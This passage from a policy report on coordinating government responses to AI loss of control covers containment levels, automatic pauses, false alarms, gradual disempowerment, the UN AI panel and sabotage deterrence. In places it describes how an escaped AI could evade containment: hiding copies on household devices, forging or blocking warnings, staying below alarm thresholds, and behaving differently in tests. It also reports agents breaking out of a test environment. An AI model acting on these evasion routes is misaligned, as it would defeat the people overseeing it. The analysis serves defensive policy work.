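Gruetzemacher considers incidents in which people have already lost control, and divides them into two types. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, but none of them is trying to escape. Automatic circuit breakers suit these cases because disconnecting the systems ends the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would then authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

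At the lowest of three levels of severity, a company can contain the system without disrupting more than one data centre. At the middle level, authorities shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. At the highest, they shut down essential infrastructure such as electricity, which could affect food, water and medical care for billions of people.

The framework relies mainly on decisions by people because the AI system would be an adversary, but Gruetzemacher concedes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide. The most severe measures also require high-confidence confirmation, which may be slow to obtain. The framework therefore allows exceptions, such as automatic shutdowns that trigger only at extreme thresholds, or standing instructions for operators who can no longer reach anyone in charge.

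Containment would also have to last. An AI system might hide pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitored the news and reassembled the system when governments relaxed their measures. One country that reconnected its networks too early could undo the work of the others. Gruetzemacher says one of the framework's most significant limitations is that it does not discuss international coordination. Coordination capacity would have to fill that gap, for instance with an agreed procedure for deciding when it is safe to reconnect.

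### How fast AI is progressing

Nobody has measured how fast a takeover would be. The best available evidence is about the pace of AI progress, particularly whether AI is speeding up its own development.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on the company's own computer code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

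That does not mean AI is becoming dangerous seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad indexes of AI ability show no similar break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests that the jump happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rapid fall may not continue.

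METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more direct estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

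In the takeover scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a model speeds up its company's research tenfold. Progress at twice the earlier rate is a much smaller speedup, but even then, a preparedness plan that would have stayed current for a year may be out of date in six months.

### Deciding in advance

Governments can save time by settling some questions before an emergency, for example by delegating authority. On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager of American air traffic control, ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land without waiting for approval from his superiors. For AI, governments could authorize duty officers to send certain warnings and a named official to order cloud companies to isolate servers. If this removed the permission and decision steps entirely, the quick response would take three and a half hours instead of six, and the slow one would take 37 days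 after detection instead of 46.

Triggers agreed in advance shorten the argument over whether a danger is serious enough to act on. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants in European exercises on AI crises asked for them. Astronomers already have such a trigger for asteroids, but an AI trigger needs a measurement that reliably rises with the danger.

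Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as one such measurement. Companies would adopt common limits on loss, and each would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes work on shared measures but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit, unless the limits also included other tests.

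The fastest option is an automatic pause, which requires no human decision at all. Stock markets have used such pauses for years.

### The five-second halt of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when a large investor began using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. Other programs bought them and quickly sold them on. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

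At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM explains that under the exchange's rules, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not complete any trades. The pause gave buyers time to return without letting prices fall further. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to recover.

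No official could have understood the problem and ordered a halt that quickly. American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the crash. The exchange's computers could act without identifying the cause, because they only had to detect that the next trades could push the price down too far. The exchange also fully controlled the market it was halting, and a five-second pause would have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

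The halt did not end the disorder. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes how the trouble moved to the stock market, where many trading firms' automatic systems also paused. With so few buyers left, some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares across all American exchanges.

An AI pause in one country could fail because an escaped system might move its work to data centres elsewhere. Governments would need matching rules, or at least an automatic message telling the others that a pause had begun. The message would also help reassure rivals, who might otherwise wonder why a country had suddenly disconnected its data centres.

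### When the alarm is false

Automatic action is dangerous when a false alarm can trigger a seriously damaging response. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

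A trigger can also cause the behaviour it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

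The cost of each response matters because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trigger produces one false alarm a year and a real takeover attempt comes once in twenty years. Over twenty years, 20 of the 21 alarms would be false. If each alarm paused one company's AI agents for an hour at a cost of £10 million, the total would be £210 million, a reasonable price for reducing the damage from a £100 billion crisis by even 1 percent. If each alarm instead shut down a country's networks for a day at a cost of £5 billion, the total would be £105 billion, more than the cost of the crisis itself.

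Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that the threshold for each measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. Short, local pauses are good candidates for automation, but people should decide whether to shut down national infrastructure. An intelligent adversary makes automation harder still, because it could stay just below a known threshold or set off the alarm on purpose.

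### Forged and blocked messages

A capable AI system might try to disrupt the warnings. It could forge a message from Washington or block a real one.

Encryption can protect messages in transit, and the Moscow hotline's single-use keys are a good model. Mathematicians have proved that if such a key is random and as long as the message, nobody can read the message without it, however much computing power they have. A check code made with another single-use key also exposes any change to the message, unless a forger guesses the right code, which is very unlikely. Couriers would have to carry the keys between capitals, which is practical for a channel with two members and little traffic.

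AI has found weaknesses in ordinary internet encryption, so governments should build any other part of an AI channel with post-quantum methods from the start. They could not replace its encryption during an emergency, since even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption until the first half of 2027.

Deceiving people is easier than breaking good encryption. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Such a trick would be harder if officers used written messages and code words agreed in person, and had to confirm unusual messages over a second channel.

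A system that has taken over every cable and satellite could still block the channel. Separate radio equipment would help, and frequent tests would let the other side notice a blockage within an hour or so. Its officers would not know the reason for the silence, so both governments would need to agree beforehand not to treat it as a sign of attack.

The hardest case is an authentic message with false contents. If an AI system had corrupted an American agency's monitoring, American officials might honestly tell Beijing that everything was under control. Encryption cannot prevent this, so messages should include evidence that the other side can check on its own computers, such as the addresses of servers under attack.

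### Warning before the takeover starts

A more basic objection is that by the time governments have something to report, they have already lost. This is true of a takeover that lasts a few hours and gives no earlier sign. Gruetzemacher sets aside scenarios in which people cannot regain control, because no response would help. The remedy is to make such scenarios less likely beforehand, for example by building power plants that people can always shut down by hand.

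The usual reply is that coordination is useful mainly for sharing warnings before a takeover. A company might find that a new model copies itself in a test, or that an agent has left its test environment and attacked another organisation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A government could share such a finding weeks or months before a more capable system tried the same thing in earnest. In the three-week takeover above, a slow response would come 25 days late, so a clear warning 25 days before the takeover began would give officials enough time, if they used it.

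This reply is convincing for takeovers that develop from problems people have already seen. It also makes testing and routine notices of near misses look more useful than a line that officials save for the final emergency, although the line would still be valuable in a takeover that lasted weeks.

Early warnings may not come, however. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that people can modify openly available models with little oversight. A company might also withhold a worrying result for fear of falling behind competitors.

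Officials may also ignore warnings, as TEPCO's managers did before Fukushima, and too many weak alarms would make this more likely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, fear that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will raise alarms over lesser problems and others will stop taking the danger seriously. They propose separating incidents that are fairly easy to contain from those that could cause national damage. Duty officers could use a similar scale to report a minor escape without declaring an emergency. Their governments could agree in advance how many such reports, or how serious a report, should lead to a pause in testing or release.

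## Their use if control is lost gradually and no crisis comes

People warning of an AI takeover can report an event, such as a model copying itself in a test, but there may never be such an event if people lose control over decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this gradual loss could happen without any AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

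### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI could end it by doing the same work better or more cheaply.

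In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would make things for whoever still had money, perhaps other companies run by AI. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone watching wages for a warning would see them rising until quite late.

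A government funded by taxes on workers has reason to keep them productive and fairly content. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and their citizens often have less say. Rulers also need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, but automated surveillance and weapons would make rulers less dependent on them. Culture has a similar safeguard, since beliefs that ruin a community tend to die out with it. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such beliefs alive.

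The obvious remedy, using one system to repair another, could leave people with little power. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

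### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although resistance has often changed the course of technologies. People also act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour causes a run on a bank, so fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists. Gradual decline might then not stay gradual, and crisis mechanisms might still be needed.

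Kulveit and colleagues are not sure that people would notice the problem, since a growing economy could hide it. They also doubt that people could coordinate to stop it, because firms and countries that hold back would lose to those that don't. These are reasons to expect that resistance would be hard, but not that it would fail everywhere. Nineteenth-century factory owners also faced fierce competition, and workers still won shorter hours. But those workers had leverage when they went on strike because the owners needed their labor, and AI would remove that leverage.

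Another objection is that people with honest, capable AI advisers would ask them how to stay in control. That might help a government, but it would help less in a market, where an honest adviser might correctly tell each company to automate even if all of them would be better off if they all held back.

The evidence for the theory of gradual disempowerment is mostly indirect. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through many waves of automation. Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil came. Gradual disempowerment looks possible, and good institutions may be able to slow it, but Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

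### Why crisis mechanisms miss it

The usual definitions of an AI incident require a discrete event, and Karson and Koh explicitly exclude slow-onset problems from their proposed US–China channel. Even the slow problems they mention are technical, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The exclusion is sensible for a channel staffed by duty officers, but it means that some other body would have to handle slow harm.

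Suppose that in 2035 an American duty officer wrote to Beijing that AI now drafted 64 percent of American regulations, up from 61 percent a year earlier. There would have been no incident, and Beijing would have no reason to reply. The officer could send a similar message every year until AI drafted all American regulations.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. That work would fall to labour, tax and education ministries, not to the officials who staff crisis lines. But countries could not do it entirely alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limited AI's influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least say.

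### When states act on slow harm

The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call threats of this kind "creeping crises". Such crises build up over a long time and produce smaller warning events. Public attention comes and goes, and authorities do too little. Damage to the ozone layer and antibiotic resistance both began this way, but governments dealt with them very differently.

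In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that required little more than research and data sharing. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Halley station in Antarctica had fallen by roughly 40 percent. In September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused this loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

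The Halley research station in Antarctica had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Without the long ground record, scientists would have found it harder to show that anything had changed. This is a good reason to start measuring people's influence now, because nobody can collect the missing years later.

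The Montreal Protocol also requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases already covered without a new round of ratification. By 1992, governments had replaced their goal of halving CFCs with one of ending nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising even though countries reported almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

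Scientists have warned about antibiotic resistance for even longer. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, said in 1945 that doses too small to kill bacteria would make them resistant. In 2019, resistant infections directly killed an estimated 1.27 million people. WHO has had a global action plan and a shared monitoring system since 2015. In 2024, UN members set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10 percent by 2030, but no treaty limits how many antibiotics a country may use. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 percent of the combinations of drug and bacterium that WHO tracks.

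Measurement alone is not enough. CFCs were easier to restrict than antibiotics because relatively few companies made them, and those companies could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. Antibiotics have millions of prescribers, each course can help the person who takes it, and replacements are scarce. Deaths from resistant infections are also less visible, because many are recorded simply as pneumonia or blood poisoning.

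Few companies make frontier models or the chips that run them, so governments could regulate the producers, as they did with CFCs. But the use of AI is more like that of antibiotics, because each company or ministry that hands work over to it usually gains something. Regulation would limit something that people want and cannot easily replace.

The table compares four functions of the ozone agreement with what exists for AI.

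| Function | Ozone | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | Independent stations measure gases in the air | Mostly companies' own figures and tests of what models can do |
| Regular review | Expert reports at least every four years | Annual reports from a UN panel |
| Agreed thresholds | Legal limits on production and use | None between states |
| Raising the alarm | Experts report to governments that can tighten the limits | The UN panel can publish warnings, but governments need not answer |

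### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses existing research in an annual report. It does not prescribe policy or cover military AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa became co-chairs. The Dialogue gives all 193 member states, along with companies and researchers, a place to discuss the panel's findings, according to Fudan University.

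The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the economy, democracy, and culture and personal autonomy. These three overlap closely with the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues examine. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

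One measurement in the UN panel's report shows that the panel has much more work to do. The complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That is a wide range, since it means growth of between 3.3 and 8 times in a year. The measurement also covers only what AI can do, and a country could have very capable AI while its people still made the decisions.

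The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Zhang (2026) reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* that it ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative global governance system. There is no public sign that governments agreed on what to measure or on a threshold. The panel's next annual report will inform a second session in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded.

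The panel can also issue warnings between its annual reports, but a sudden event prompted the first one. Its first thematic brief, announced on 21 September in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The brief warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control.

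Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. This matters for gradual loss of control, which would happen through people's decisions to hand over work. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies decline when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and the panel already lacks the support of the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

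### A threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI's figures on its own research show what a threshold for slow change might look like. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of assigned tasks that its agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

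Suppose governments agreed that a share of 50 percent would require a company to admit outside reviewers and its government to respond to their findings in writing. The share for shorter tasks rose 23 points in seven months, or about 3.3 points a month. At that pace it would reach 50 percent a little over a month after the October figure. The share for longer tasks rose about 3.1 points a month and would take almost five months. The choice of task length would therefore shift the review by more than three months.

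Only the companies have the data, so they would have to report it. OpenAI supports legally requiring AI companies to publicly track how much AI is speeding up its own development. But OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. Outside auditors would need to check a sample of the logs.

Even honestly reported figures could be misleading. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The hypothetical figures below show how much such a change could matter.

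| | Easier tasks as a share of the total | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| A year later | 26% | 80% | 35% | 47% |

Between March and October, the overall rate doubles even though the agents do not improve. Over the following year they improve a lot, but researchers trust them with harder work, so the rate barely changes and stays below the threshold.

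A fixed set of tests avoids this problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Development would halt once an independent body measured a horizon of more than two months. OpenAI's own threshold for halting includes AI that, for several months, produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The post argues that this threshold comes too late and cannot be measured.

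Fixed tests have weaknesses too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored, and that the topics were public, so companies could train for them. METR (2026) has since enlarged the whole set from 170 to 228 tasks. This makes the measure more reliable, but governments using it would have to decide whether old and new scores were comparable.

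None of these figures measures who is in charge. By August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The share of experiments that no person chose or reviewed might be a better measure of loss of control. But it would be easy to game, because a researcher could keep it at zero by clicking "approve" on 200 proposals a day.

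### Do crisis bodies help or get in the way?

Bodies built for emergencies may draw attention and staff away from slow change. Work on antibiotic resistance provides some evidence of this. Most countries that answered a survey by Sara Tomczyk and colleagues (2021) reported that Covid had limited their ability to work with partners on resistance. The UN panel's choice of subject for its first brief also suggests that emergencies draw attention away from slow change, though it is only one brief.

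The opposing view, that governments can give existing bodies new work, is convincing for testing institutes. Kulveit and colleagues want tests of how well models can sway people's emotions, write persuasively or invent ideologies. Institutes that already test each new model for hacking could add these tests and publish the trend every year. They would still need help from statistical offices, which hold the data on wages and taxes.

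Verification would be less useful here. Its methods could help confirm how much computing a company devotes to automated research, but they cannot show whether a minister understands the law she is signing. A crisis line would be of almost no use, while incident reports would be of some use if someone counted them each year and looked for trends.

The companies' proposals mainly concern new models. Gizmodo reported in June 2026 that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development, so that society could keep pace. A slowdown would allow time to study the problem and write rules. But companies and ministries could keep handing work to the models they already had, so the organisation would also need to track how people were using those models.

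## Their use in a conflict between states with advanced AI

A conflict between states with advanced AI would give officials many incidents to report, unlike a gradual loss of human control, which might never produce one. But each government would have to judge whether the messages it received were lies.

### How a conflict could start

Autonomous weapons could misinterpret each other's actions. Suppose the American navy programs a crewless boat to approach any vessel it cannot identify, and the Chinese navy programs one to fire on any vessel that keeps approaching after a warning. The two meet in the South China Sea. Each does what its designers intended, and the American boat sinks. If both belong to larger groups, other boats may join in before an officer on either side understands what is happening. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear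 that the speed of such weapons could cause "flash wars".

A cyberattack run by AI could leave its victims unsure whom to blame. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A model's country of origin therefore reveals little about who is using it. Anthropic could trace the hackers because they used its own service, but a group running a downloaded model on rented servers could not be traced this way. Attackers also plant false clues, as the Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics did when they made their code look North Korean.

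A government might also attack a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project while they still could. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try to dominate the others.

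The sabotage would escalate from spying and secret interference with training to open cyberattacks and finally missiles aimed at data centres. To make this less dangerous, states would explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of standoff may arise by default, and cites earlier sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. These precedents are weak because each saboteur was either already at war with its target or much stronger than it. A game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also ends in mutual sabotage, although both countries would grow faster if they cooperated.

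*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives the fullest criticism. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and a state can always take one more without clearly crossing a line. States might hide their data centres, and sabotage might only delay a project. The threat of sabotage may not be credible either, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

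Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison is misleading because MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliation. They do propose a line, fully automated AI research, which they expect would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work with vague lines, as it seems to against cyberattacks on the American power grid.

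Automated research is a harder threshold to detect than this suggests. OpenAI's figures suggest that automation grows gradually, so a rival watching from abroad would see no obvious moment to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that other states can detect a stage of progress at which stopping a project still prevents superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about whether it matters who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not, because fear of sabotage deters a project whoever is responsible. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. If a training run fails for no known reason, its engineers may blame a software bug or the wrong country. For the warning to work, the saboteur would have to admit what it had done, explain why, and say what would make it stop, which requires a communication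 channel with its rival.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still make the state spend money on protection, which would slow it down. They concede a lot here, because a slower race can still end in war.

The balance may also get worse with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as projects become harder to sabotage secretly, only the threat of missiles may be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry resilient enough that nobody gains much by attacking it. Mazarr,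 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Governments will probably protect their projects, because criminals can also rob a data centre that a rival can easily sabotage.

### What opponents need to tell each other

All three kinds of conflict would give a crisis line, or a body behind it, four tasks:

| Task | Typical message | Why the other side may doubt it |
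|---|---|---|
| Explain an accident | "Our boat fired because of a fault." | An attacker would give the same excuse |
| Settle who did what | "We did not attack your power grid." | The best evidence may be secret |
| Show restraint | "We have recalled our drones." | The drones could return within an hour |
| Arrange a halt | "Both sides stop at noon." | Whoever stops first is exposed |

When two governments face an escaped model, both want to know the truth, and one that lies about the model mostly harms itself. In a conflict between states, however, each side can gain from the other's mistakes. The facts that would help them contain a shared danger, such as where a system is running or how to disable it, would also help them choose targets. A fast link between opponents is therefore of little use unless their messages include evidence that the recipient can check.

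An incident channel limited to shared dangers, like the one Elmgren and Koh propose, may exclude these messages. States in a conflict would then communicate mostly over military lines.

Fighting is especially hard to halt when it involves autonomous weapons, because some may be out of contact when their owners agree to stop. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. A drone cut off by jamming could likewise fight on. Engineers could design such weapons to stop unless they regularly receive a new order, but an enemy could then disable them by jamming the orders. Navies would probably resist a requirement to design weapons this way unless both sides adopted it.

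### Rules for encounters

American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Under it, ships must stay well clear of each other, signal what they are about to do, and not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Aircraft must not practise attacks on ships. The navies report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

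The agreement worked fairly well. During the 1973 Middle East war, about 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985) gives much of the credit to naval officers who dealt with each other directly and with little publicity. Each navy also had reason to comply because the other could easily retaliate.

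But the rules could not resolve disputes over where each side was allowed to operate. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones sent to assert a right to pass through Soviet waters off Crimea. China also disputes where American patrols are allowed to go. The United States and China have had their own non-binding rules for encounters at sea since 2014, alongside their regular maritime talks.

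An American national commission on AI suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, according to Ruhl. Engineers can write such rules into software, which won't break them in anger as a captain might break the 1972 rules. But an opponent who knows that a crewless boat always gives way can force it to go wherever they want. Captains may also take more risks with a boat that has no crew. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines as the drone's mother ship was about to recover it. China returned the drone five days later. Seizing a boat with a crew would have been far more dangerous.

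The 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons has a narrower purpose, and neither side can check whether the other keeps to it. It also leaves out the warning systems that inform a decision to launch. An officer with ten minutes to act on an AI system's report of incoming missiles has formal control but little real choice. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition is the reason to talk. The statement may be most valuable as a basis for further commitments, such as the wider promise on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Nobody has said how either side would verify that promise.

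The memorandum on military crisis communication would be more practical, but the two militaries have only agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks. By early December, there was no public evidence that the memorandum had been signed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials another deadline.

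### Links for more than two governments

A conflict between states with advanced AI may involve more than two of them. Connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 separate lines, and many pairs have none.

The United Nations launched a directory of contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024. More than 100 states have named a diplomat, a technical specialist or both for other states to contact in an emergency. UN staff send test messages to see who answers. Governments could add AI contacts at little cost. But the directory doesn't provide secure equipment or oblige anyone to reply, and the people listed may not have close access to anyone who commands armed forces.

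CATALINK, a more ambitious proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, would give the leaders of nuclear-armed states simple devices for exchanging short messages over a network that can keep working when the internet fails. The designs would be public, so each state could check the equipment for hidden flaws. This addresses mistrust of the hardware well, but it doesn't solve the political problem that every new member brings its own disputes. Two rivals may also not want a third government to see them back down.

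A dialogue among fewer states may be easier to start. EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks. If it goes ahead, it would be a natural place to discuss AI in warning systems.

### War games

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, four teams typically play governments, such as the United States and China, and leading technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying its system, and the game's developers say this worry has grown over time. The developers also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This counts against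 MAIM, whose advocates treat the fragile supply chain as a means of control.

Other games concern the military use of AI. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a simulation in Washington, played by political staff and China specialists, in which an AI-enabled defence system threatens to push a crisis out of control. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, documents an earlier series of games at the Hoover Institution, in which participants from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool during a crisis over Taiwan. Members of that team also compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar, but the models' could be more aggressive.

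In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. In 86 percent, an accident made some action more severe than the one the model had chosen, and the opponent could not see that it was an accident. A trusted explanation would help most in that situation.

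These results show which misunderstandings are plausible, but not how likely they are. Language models may not make the decisions a president would, and Americans playing Chinese leaders may act on American assumptions. None of the published studies compares the same crisis with and without a crisis line, though organisers could easily do so by giving the line to half of the groups.

### How a crisis line can make things worse

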